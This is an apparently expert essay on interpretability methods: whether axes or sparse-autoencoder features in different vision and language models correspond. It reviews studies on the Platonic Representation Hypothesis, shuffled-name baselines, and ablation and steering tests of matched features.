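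A classifier's labels are only index numbers, so they don't encode any similarity between beer bottles and wine bottles. If both have high values on the same axis, the reason is probably that they look alike. Still, the list of classes reflects how people use nouns, and it determines which differences the model has to learn.

Another problem is that a labelled sample of 100 images per class must include training images, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class and the labels of its test set aren't public. The classifiers had probably learned to place many of these training images close to others of the same class, which would raise ρ and bring the effective sample size closer to 1,000.

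### A stronger design

Most of these problems have simple remedies, and a better experiment could use the same tools:

1. Apply ICA to each model separately, using individual images and a large vocabulary.
2. Average each image axis over the images of a class, and use one text vector for the whole class name. Drop names that belong to two classes.
3. Match the axes on some of the classes.
4. Measure the correlations of the matched axes on the remaining classes.
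5. Shuffle the names among the classes and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
6. Repeat everything with image models that learned without labels or text.

The order of steps 1 and 2 matters because running ICA on 1,000 class averages with 768 dimensions would probably produce many axes that each point at a single class. By the rough calculation used earlier for word vectors, such an axis could have an excess kurtosis of about 590 (768²/1,000) even if the data had no real structure. With 100,000 independent images, the figure is about 6. Using individual images helps less if a classifier gives all images of a class nearly the same representation.

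An axis that points at one class is also likely to produce a false match. If the class scores 27 standard deviations above the mean on the image axis, and its name scores 10 above the mean on a word axis, the class alone contributes 27 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.27 to a correlation over 1,000 classes. Recomputing the correlation with each class left out in turn would expose such a match.

#### Shuffling the names

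In step 5, all images of a class have to stay together. Shuffling the 100,000 rows individually would break up the classes and make the baseline too low, by a factor of about seven if ρ is 0.5. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives the general rule that shuffles of grouped samples must preserve the grouping.

A restricted shuffle can also test how specific a match is. In this test, a researcher exchanges names only within branches of the class hierarchy, so dog breeds swap names with other dog breeds and vehicles with other vehicles. If an image axis and a word axis both just separate dogs from everything else, their correlation will hardly change. This wouldn't make the match false, but it would show that the shared property is no finer than "dog". If the correlation drops, it must depend on differences between breeds.

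#### Holding out related classes

Choosing the held-out classes at random makes the test too easy, because the matching can use 100 dog breeds and the test 20 others. The test classes are then nearly copies of the ones that determined the match. Holding out whole branches of the class hierarchy, such as all dogs, avoids this.

But a sparse axis may not respond to anything outside its own branch. An alcohol axis matched without any drinks would be matched on noise, and one tested without any drinks would appear to fail. For such axes, it makes more sense to split the branch, for example by matching with beer bottles and testing with red wine. The result then supports the narrower claim that the axes respond similarly to drinks, which is enough to justify the label "alcohol".

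A larger set of classes would make this easier. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used 5,942 classes from ImageNet-21K after removing the 1,000 that their image models had seen in training.

#### An experiment that already comes close

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues followed much of this design but tested whole spaces rather than individual axes. They represented each class by the average of its image vectors, and each class name, even one of several words, by the average of its vectors across Wikipedia sentences. They removed names shared by two classes. They reported CLIP's results separately because it had learned from text.

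They then fitted a rotation from image space to text space on 70% of the classes and tested it on the other 30%. For each test class, they checked whether the correct name was among the nearest of 79,059 candidates. With the best pair of models, ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B, the correct name was among the nearest 100 for 64% of the classes. For about one class in twenty, the nearest candidate was the correct name.

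| Baseline | Correct name among the nearest 100 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% |
| Text vectors with only word length and frequency | 0.61% |
| Shuffled words | 0.11% |

The baseline with length and frequency is also a good idea for axis matching, since common words may refer to things that people often photograph. It falls far below 64%, so frequency can't be the main explanation here.

The ResNet models, which learned from ImageNet labels, did best. The MAE models, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images without labels or captions, did worst, but still far better than the baselines. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues regard the MAE result as their strongest evidence, because the agreement apparently has to come from the visual world itself. But they estimate that a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds to a coarse category of meaning. They also split the data by class rather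 than by branch, so some test classes probably had close relatives among the training classes.

### Do vision and language models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that text and image models come to represent the world in the same way as they improve, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they compared the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two lists overlapped more for stronger language models.

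Showing that the two models share a space would make shared axes more plausible but wouldn't establish them, because distances and neighbours stay the same when a model's axes rotate.

#### Evidence for agreement

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared the language model DeepSeek-V3 with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions. For each image, they found the other image whose caption was closest to its own according to DeepSeek-V3, then ranked that second image among all the others by its closeness to the first according to DINOv2. Their score is twice the average rank divided by the number of other images, so a score near 0 means almost perfect prediction and a score near 1 means chance.

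The score was about 0.10 from text to images and 0.30 from images to text. CLIP's text and image models, which were trained together, reached only about 0.25. CLIP's inability to process long captions does not fully explain this low score, because with captions short enough for CLIP, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the separately trained pair.

A score of 0.10 still allows a lot of disagreement. It means that the nearest neighbour by caption is, on average, about 5% of the way down the list by image, or around position 50 in a set of 1,000 images.

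The same study also indicates how much information a class label leaves out. Acevedo and colleagues took pairs of ImageNet photographs from the same class and tested how well DINOv2's neighbours for one photograph predicted its neighbours for the other. The best score was about 0.35, even though the same model processed both. This can't be compared directly with the 0.10 for captions because the datasets differ, but it suggests that even two identical models would look rather different if they were linked only by class.

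*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels (2025)* also reports agreement between vision-only and language-only models and finds that this agreement reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgements.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the neighbour overlap between text and vision models depends heavily on the captions. On the Wikipedia images, whose captions are short and noisy, the highest overlap between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B was 0.143, compared with about 0.01 by chance and 0.538 for two vision models. On two datasets with better captions, the overlap between text and vision models rose above 0.3, higher than for CLIP, but stayed well below that for two models of the same kind.

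#### Coarse or fine

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this agreement covers only broad categories. A set of just 1,024 items may contain only a few other cars to match with a picture of a car, so both models pick the same ones. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer overlap, though both are sensible.

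They tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62. When they instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew, so the structure they share is real but coarse.

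Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet results are the closest to the class-name experiment. They used a language model to write long captions for the validation images, averaged the representations within each class, and correlated the distances between classes in one model with those in another. The correlation was 0.79 between text and vision models, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. So text and vision models agree less than vision models do with each other, even at the level of whole classes, where agreement is strongest.

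Without averaging, the same measure was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest directions of each representation, and it fell to 0.55 when they kept all of them. If most of the agreement lies in three broad directions, it can't be evidence for a hundred matching axes. Herbst and colleagues, who measured neighbour overlap instead, needed about 100 principal components to capture most of the agreement. These results are compatible because a few broad directions can determine most of the large distances, while picking the nearest neighbours requires more detail. Even if two models share 100 dimensions, their axes can be rotated differently within them.

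How the inputs are paired also matters. Koepke and colleagues found that neighbour overlap fell when they paired each image with several captions or each caption with several images. Linking 100 photographs to one class name is an extreme case of pairing many images with one text.

#### Does agreement grow with ability?

The hypothesis also predicts that better models agree more. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and found that the trend flattens for recent ones when their ability is measured with reasoning benchmarks. Herbst and colleagues blame the Wikipedia captions for this. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge scores and agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia data but 0.66 on a dataset with detailed captions written by people. Shortening those captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only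 to 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

Some of the apparent trend comes from model size. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* rescaled the scores with its shuffled baseline, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues object that this "local" agreement is also coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

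Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) think much of the dispute comes from using measures that differ in strictness. The hypothesis makes a strong claim, that models converge on a common representation, but the evidence for it is neighbour overlap, one of the weakest criteria.

It's also unclear whether the gap will close. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist in larger models. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) are more optimistic, but only about models trained to give similar representations to two views of the same thing. They prove that such models end up with the same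 representation, apart from a rotation, if the views in both kinds of data are related in the same way to the same world. Language models that predict the next word aren't trained this way. A text encoder that is, with 109 million parameters, agreed better with vision models than language models 660 times its size did.

Even this ideal case allows an arbitrary rotation, so it gives no reason to expect individual axes to match.

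#### Testing held-out class names

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) comes closest to the stronger design. Murphy and Brostow used 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that were trained on ImageNet labels but had never processed text. For every class name, they computed the direction inside a language model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. For every ImageNet class, they computed the direction inside a classifier that most increases that class's score.

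They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions using just under 600 class names, and kept 120 classes for testing. They also excluded from the fit the test classes' neighbours in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's classes. Then they rotated a language model's direction for a test class into a classifier's representation space and added it to the classifier's representations of 500 images.

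This raised the target class's score relative to the other classes by 3.10 on a logarithmic scale, multiplying its odds by about 20. With shuffled names, the increase was only 0.06. The transfer also worked from classifiers to language models, and all 437 pairs of models showed a positive effect in both directions.

The rotated direction had only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction for the class, which raised the score by 13.5. About two-thirds of the increase also went to the target's siblings in WordNet, such as other dogs if the target was a breed of dog. The target beat all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. As with the neighbour measures, most of the agreement concerns broad categories, but some of it is specific to the class.

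Labels may have been essential to this result. Murphy and Brostow also tried DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without labels, and added a simple classifier on top. These models agreed less with language models than versions with random layers. The DINO models' ordinary representations do align with those of language models, so the failure concerns the directions that control the output rather than everything the models represent.

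#### Whole spaces and single axes

These studies give good evidence that text and image models partly share a space, mostly at the level of broad categories. None of them tests individual axes, because their measures either ignore rotations or, in the two experiments with class names, depend on a fitted rotation.

In the translation tests with word vectors, a rotation worked well, but matched ICA axes did much worse. Representations from text and image models are less alike than two sets of word vectors, so an even smaller share of their axes is likely to match. The best candidates are axes for broad categories with distinctive pictures and vocabulary, which could well include alcoholic drinks.

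The only evidence so far on individual axes is the plot by Yamagiwa and colleagues. They have published their code and data, so other researchers could calculate the missing correlations, average them by class and compare the results with those from shuffled names.

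## Checking whether matched axes do the same thing

The correlation between two axes can be strong on held-out inputs and exceed every baseline even when the axes encode different properties. Tests against chance only show that the axes are related. A researcher has to study the inputs on which the axes disagree to find out what each one encodes. Finding out how the networks use the axes also requires changing the activations along each axis and measuring the effect on the outputs.

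### Real correlations between different properties

The examples below are made up. In each of them the correlation is real, so new inputs would confirm it.

#### Both axes follow something simple

Suppose an axis in model A encodes how technical a word is, and an axis in model B encodes how old-fashioned it is. Technical and old-fashioned words are both rare, so each axis might correlate at −0.7 with word frequency. Even if the axes have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

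Token position can have the same effect. Reference lists and sign-offs both come near the end of a document, so an axis for references and an axis for sign-offs will both rise with position.

A partial correlation removes the influence of a suspected property F:

(r_AB − r_AF × r_BF) / √((1 − r_AF²)(1 − r_BF²))

If the two word axes had a measured correlation of 0.55, the partial correlation would be (0.55 − 0.49)/0.51 = 0.12, so frequency would explain nearly all of the match. The formula removes only linear relationships with properties the researcher has thought of. The partial correlation is also near zero if both axes encode only frequency, in which case the match is correct but any label other than "frequency" would be wrong.

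#### One model splits what the other keeps whole

Suppose 2% of inputs involve dogs. Model A has one dog feature. Model B has a feature for large dogs, active on 1.6% of inputs, and a feature for small dogs, active on 0.4%. If every feature outputs 1 or 0, A's dog feature has a correlation of 0.89 with B's large-dog feature and 0.44 with B's small-dog feature.

One-to-one matching pairs A's "dog" feature with B's "large dog" feature. Their correlation is 0.89, but copying the label "dog" to B's feature would be inaccurate because that feature misses a fifth of all dogs. If B split dogs evenly between two features, each would have a correlation of 0.70 with A's feature.

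B's two features add up to exactly A's one, so a weighted sum reveals the split. The researcher can check whether the matched B axis and a few of B's other axes together predict A's axis much better than the matched axis does alone. The chance level is higher for weighted sums, as explained earlier.

A general feature can also stay inactive on inputs where its concept is plainly present, because a narrower feature activates instead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* cites work by Chanin and colleagues on this problem, called feature absorption. They found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't solve it.

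#### Mixed features

Suppose a neuron in model A outputs 2 × cars + Italy, and a neuron in model B outputs 2 × cars + chess. If the three features are independent and have equal variance, the neurons correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. On texts about Italy that don't mention cars, only A's neuron is active. Switching off A's neuron would change how A handles those texts, and switching off B's neuron would change how B handles texts about chess.

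Dravid and colleagues offer a theory of why such mixtures differ between networks. Features compete for a limited number of neurons. Independently trained networks tend to give a feature a neuron mostly to itself if it greatly reduces their errors. Less useful features are mixed together, and each network can mix them differently. In this theory, a feature is matchable if it contributes more variance to its best neuron than everything else combined.

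The easiest check is to scale both axes to variance 1 and read the inputs on which they differ most. Here those inputs would be about Italy and chess.

#### Only the top examples agree

Researchers often label an axis by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 texts are about earthquakes, and that an axis in model A and an axis in model B both output 10 on each of those ten. A's axis also outputs 1 on 200 texts about geology, and B's axis outputs 1 on 200 different texts about insurance. Each axis outputs 0 on all other texts.

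The two axes have a correlation of 0.82 and the same top ten texts, so both would get the label "earthquakes". But each axis is active on 210 texts, and the top ten are the only ones they share. Without those ten, the correlation falls to −0.25. Reading a sample of weakly activating texts would also reveal the difference.

Choosing active features jointly across models can also inflate the correlations between them. *SharedSAE* compared its shared features with those of SPARC, an earlier design. SPARC's features had higher correlations between models when all four language models voted on which features to activate, but SharedSAE's had higher correlations when each model chose its own. A joint vote sets a feature to zero in every model on the same inputs, which raises the correlation whether or not the models agree about the feature. Computing each model's activations separately before correlating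 them is therefore safer.

### From watching an axis to changing it

Weak activations like those for geology and insurance may or may not affect what a network does. Correlations can't show which, because they describe what makes an axis active, not how later layers use it. Researchers test for such effects by ablation, which removes an axis's contribution while the network runs, or by steering.

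In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show that a feature's regular activity poorly predicts its role. They studied translation in two language models, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and looked for SAE features that were often active at key points in a translation prompt, using four combinations of source, target and instruction language. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four combinations. They then doubled or removed each feature and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

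In Gemma 2, only one feature improved translations when doubled and worsened them when removed in all four combinations. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Doubling it also helped in all 23 combinations that Nguyen and colleagues eventually tested, including several without English.

They also report a single such feature in Gemma 3, but that number depends on how large an effect has to be to count. Six other features had effects in the expected directions in all four combinations, though most of the effects were smaller. Another feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points when removed and also lowered it when doubled, so it clearly matters for translation, even if it doesn't work like a switch. Each of these features recurred within a single model, so the study didn't directly test matches between models. But if one feature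 can be active in four settings and do little in any of them, similar activity in two models is weak evidence of a similar role.

### Removing a feature and its match

SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds learn partly different features. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether ablating a feature in one such SAE changes the image encoder's output in the same way as ablating its match in another. The experiments used two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which produce a vector for each patch of an image.

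Each setting had five SAEs that differed only in their seed. The procedure was:

1. Sample 128 features from each SAE.
2. Match each of them to one feature in each of the other four SAEs, using the Hungarian method on the cosines between feature directions. This gives 2,560 pairs.
3. Subtract the first feature's contribution from every vector at the layer, run the remaining layers, and record the change in the output.
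4. Do the same with the matched feature.
5. Compare the two changes over 500 images that had played no part in training the SAEs.

If δ is the change from removing the first feature and δ′ the change from removing its match, the output error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the first change. A matched feature with exactly the right effect at half strength would only just pass.

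| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Share | Share with a bound of 0.1 | Share with a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 11.9% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 41.3% | 33.7% | 46.3% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 69.9% | 61.1% | 74.9% |

Pairs rarely pass the test by accident. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE kept random directions and learned only when to activate them. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Karl Li shuffled the matches among trained features. In a third control, one of 5,120 pairs passed when the SAEs were trained on random numbers with the same covariances as the real data.

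Karl Li had designed the test on a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 40.5% of pairs passed. Halving the number of features raised the pass rate to 69.9%, which fits the earlier evidence that smaller SAEs vary less between seeds. Moving from layer 11 to layer 6 lowered it to 11.9%. Depth may not be the only reason, because the layer 6 SAEs were much denser, with 552 features active on a typical vector.

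#### Why pairs fail

Closely matching weights don't guarantee that two features do the same thing. At layer 6, 512 pairs of features had cosines above 0.7 (the threshold Paulo and Belrose used) for both their directions and the weights that compute their strengths, but 208 of those pairs failed the check. No pair below that threshold passed in any of the three main settings.

Split features explain few of the failures. Karl Li also replaced the match with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, which could recombine a split feature. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, from 1,057 to 1,104 for SigLIP, and from 1,790 to 1,852 for the smaller SAEs. Most features without a good match seem to have no equivalent in the other SAE, at least not one that is a fixed weighted sum of its features.

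A pair can fail the test even when both features should have the same label. Karl Li named features after the type of object they mostly responded to, using outlines that people had drawn on the images. Fewer than one in ten features got a name, too few to compare passing and failing pairs properly. But of the 30 failing pairs where both features had a name, 29 had the same name for both. The two features might respond to different parts of a cat. A researcher could use such a match to describe the features, but not to edit the model.

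### The layer error

Running the remaining layers for every pair is slow, so Karl Li also compared what the two features add at the layer itself. Suppose the first feature has strength z on a given vector and direction d, and its match has strength z′ and direction d′. Both directions have length 1. The squared distance between their contributions is

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z² + z′² − 2zz′(d · d′)

Summing this over all vectors and dividing by Σz² gives the layer error:

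1 + r² − 2rcρ

The terms are:

- r is the matched feature's overall strength divided by the first feature's, √(Σz′²/Σz²).
- c is the cosine between the two directions.
- ρ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, Σzz′/√(Σz² × Σz′²). For features that are rarely active, it's close to the Pearson correlation.

| r | c | ρ | Layer error | Result at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.43 | Fail |
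| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.14 | Pass |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Fail |

The first two pairs have almost the same direction and the same strength, and differ only in their activation correlation. A correlation of about 0.80 would count as a strong match in most of the studies described so far, but the pair with that correlation clearly fails here. With r = 1 and c = 0.98, a pair needs a ρ of at least 0.893 to pass.

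The third pair has a perfect correlation but fails because the matched feature is twice as strong. Correlation does not detect this difference in scale, which changes the effect of removing the feature.

The formula also gives the layer errors for the made-up SAE-like examples if we assume that each pair shares a direction. The earthquake axes have r = 1 and ρ = 0.83, so their layer error is 0.33 and they fail. For the dog and large-dog features, r and ρ are both √0.8 = 0.89, so the layer error is 1 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 and the pair passes, even though the large-dog feature is inactive for a fifth of all dogs.

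#### How well it predicts the output

Karl Li used the layer error, with a cut-off of 0.25, to predict the outcome of the full test. The predictions were wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based only on the features' weights was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the layer error after seeing the main results, but it also predicted better than the weight-based rule on new images and on a new sample of features. At layer 6 it took about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with about a second for the full test.

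One of the layer error's mistakes recurred for the same pair of features on three separate sets of images. On the last set, the pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45. The two features made similar changes at layer 11, but the one remaining layer magnified the difference between them. The error had already reached 0.41 before the encoder's final rescaling step, so that step wasn't responsible. The layer error can be used to screen many matches, but anyone who plans to rely on a particular edit should still run the full test.

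### An audit with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real image encoder, so when two SAEs disagree, there is no way to tell which is right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* avoids this problem by using a small artificial network whose inputs have 32 known features. Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise present at a random strength between 0 and 1. The network is trained to compress the features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Training put more weight on some features than others, and the network learned to represent 22 features and drop the other 10.

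The experimenter then trained SAEs with 128 latents, or learned features, on the 8-dimensional representation. A good SAE could use 4 latents per input, and a deliberately poor one could use 13. The experimenter paired each true feature with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to the feature's direction.

To test a pair, the experimenter presented the feature alone, removed its matched latent, and measured how far the network's reconstruction of that feature fell. The specificity is this fall divided by the average change in all the other features. A value near 1 means the removal affected the target feature about as much as it affected the others on average. The median specificity was 169 for the good SAE and 0 for the poor one.

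Across both SAEs, the correlation between the cosine of a match and the logarithm of its specificity was 0.657. Better matches usually had more specific effects, but the cosine accounted for only about 43% of the variation in log specificity. In a later rerun, the correlation was 0.86 for the good SAE and 0.47 for the poor one, so the cosine was less informative for the poor SAE, where a researcher would most need a warning.

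#### Two near-perfect matches with no effect

In the rerun of the good SAE, two features had matches with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, but removing the matched latents had no effect. The network had stored each of these features in the opposite direction to another feature. Feature 8, for example, pointed exactly away from feature 1, and the SAE had learned a single latent for the line they shared. That latent was always active for feature 1 and never for feature 8, but the matching ignored signs and so assigned it to both.

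Forcing the same latent to a negative value still raised feature 8, and the change was 310 times the average change in the other features. The latent was therefore useless for detecting feature 8 but very effective for steering it. Someone who wants to monitor a property has to check that the matched axis is active when the property is present, while steering requires testing what happens when the axis is pushed with the right sign.

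This mistake comes from comparing directions. Correlating activations would have revealed it, since the latent is inactive whenever feature 8 appears alone. Correlation matching can produce a similar mistake if it uses the absolute value of the correlation for features that can't be negative.

#### Limits of the audit

The abstract says that up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine of 0.90 in the poor SAE had latents that never activated. But the 77% is the earlier figure of 17 out of all 22 features, and only one of those 17 had passed 0.90. In the rerun, 3 of the 18 features that passed had such latents, which is still a problem but a much smaller one than the abstract reports.

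The results also come from one tiny network, with one training run per SAE in the rerun, and the experimenter tested each feature only on its own. A follow-up on a published SAE for GPT-2 used example sentences for 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of the matched latents never activated. This left too few matches to estimate a rate. The follow-up did find possible mixed features. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, though a flaw in how the experimenter estimated the concepts' directions could also explain this.

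### What removal tests leave open

Karl Li chose the bound of 0.25 before measuring the main settings, so the results could not influence it, but nothing about the encoders makes 0.25 the right number. Someone who wants to remove every trace of a concept needs a stricter bound than someone looking for features worth studying. The table above reports the shares at several bounds so that readers can choose their own.

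Removing a feature can also have little effect because the network has a backup. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Each feature contributed measurably to predicting its name, but when the experimenters removed fifteen of them at once, GPT-2 still gave the right answer on 98% of the prompts. A small effect therefore doesn't prove a match is false. If both features in a pair have backups, a researcher will learn little from removing them about whether they play the same role.

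Karl Li's test also avoids the main difficulty of comparing two networks. Both SAEs in a pair read the same layer of the same encoder, so their directions lie in the same space and so do the changes they cause. If the two features belong to different networks, the outputs may not even have the same number of dimensions. The researcher then needs a map T from one network's output space to the other's, and the error becomes

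Σ‖δ_B − Tδ_A‖² / Σ‖Tδ_A‖²

The result now depends on the map as well as the match. If inaccuracy in T alone produces an error of 0.2, even a perfect match will barely pass. If the networks are language models with the same vocabulary, a researcher can avoid this problem by comparing changes in the probability of each next word, which does not require fitting a map.

### Carrying an edit to a different network

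In most work on transferring edits, researchers move a direction from one network to another and check whether it has the intended effect there. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted one linear map from a smaller model to a larger one and another back. They trained the two maps together, with a penalty if mapping a representation to the other model and back changed it.

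The uneven language transfers mentioned earlier were between Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. A transferred direction tended to work either about as well as the receiving model's own or hardly at all, and directions for common languages usually transferred better. Directions for following formatting instructions did worse than those for languages.

A transfer can fail even when the receiving model has the feature, because the map between the models loses information. When Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of the 2B model and the late layers of the 9B model with the map in between, the prediction loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models on their own.

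A transferred feature can also gain a new role. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that helps switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between words. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature still did this, but it also switched attention on, which a test of the original role alone would have missed. They call this second role somewhat mysterious.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map without running any text through the models. Every language model has an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, so two models with the same vocabulary have tens of thousands of paired vectors. Maps fitted to these pairs transferred steering directions from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, where they usually had similar effects to the original directions.

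*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transfers a steering direction v from a small model to a large one as Av + p, where p is the constant that the map adds to ordinary representations. But a steering direction is a difference between two representations, so the constant cancels: (Ax + p) − (Ay + p) = A(x − y). Chen and colleagues leave p out when they transfer directions, which seems safer, since including it adds the same vector to every transferred direction.

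#### Without a map

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. Steering directions from one copy, added to another without first being mapped to its axes, disturbed its predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they did in the original. A large change in the output therefore doesn't show that an edit has transferred. The test has to measure the intended effect and compare it with the effect of random directions of the same size.

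An SAE trained on one copy also failed on the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than predicting the average. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two copies, the same SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. But even after the rotation, the correlation between a feature's activations in the two copies averaged only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

McCann reports that SAEs trained separately on different copies had nearly the same feature directions, with an average cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is hard to believe as it stands, because McCann also reports that a completely random rotation separates the copies. Under such a rotation, the best match among 4,096 candidates in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.18. The SAEs may have started from the same initial directions and moved little during training, in which case the high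 cosines would not be evidence about the models.

#### Testing single axes

Transfers like these require only that the networks share a subspace. To test whether two axes matched by correlation do the same thing, a researcher would have to remove each axis from its own network and compare how the removals affect an output that both networks produce.

The features in *SharedSAE* would suit such a test because each one has its own direction in every model. Features computed from one model recover 75% of the variance in another model's representations on average, compared with 80% for features computed from the model itself. A researcher could remove one shared feature from two of the models and compare how each model's probabilities for the following text change. Removing a different feature with a similar activation frequency from the second model would provide a baseline.
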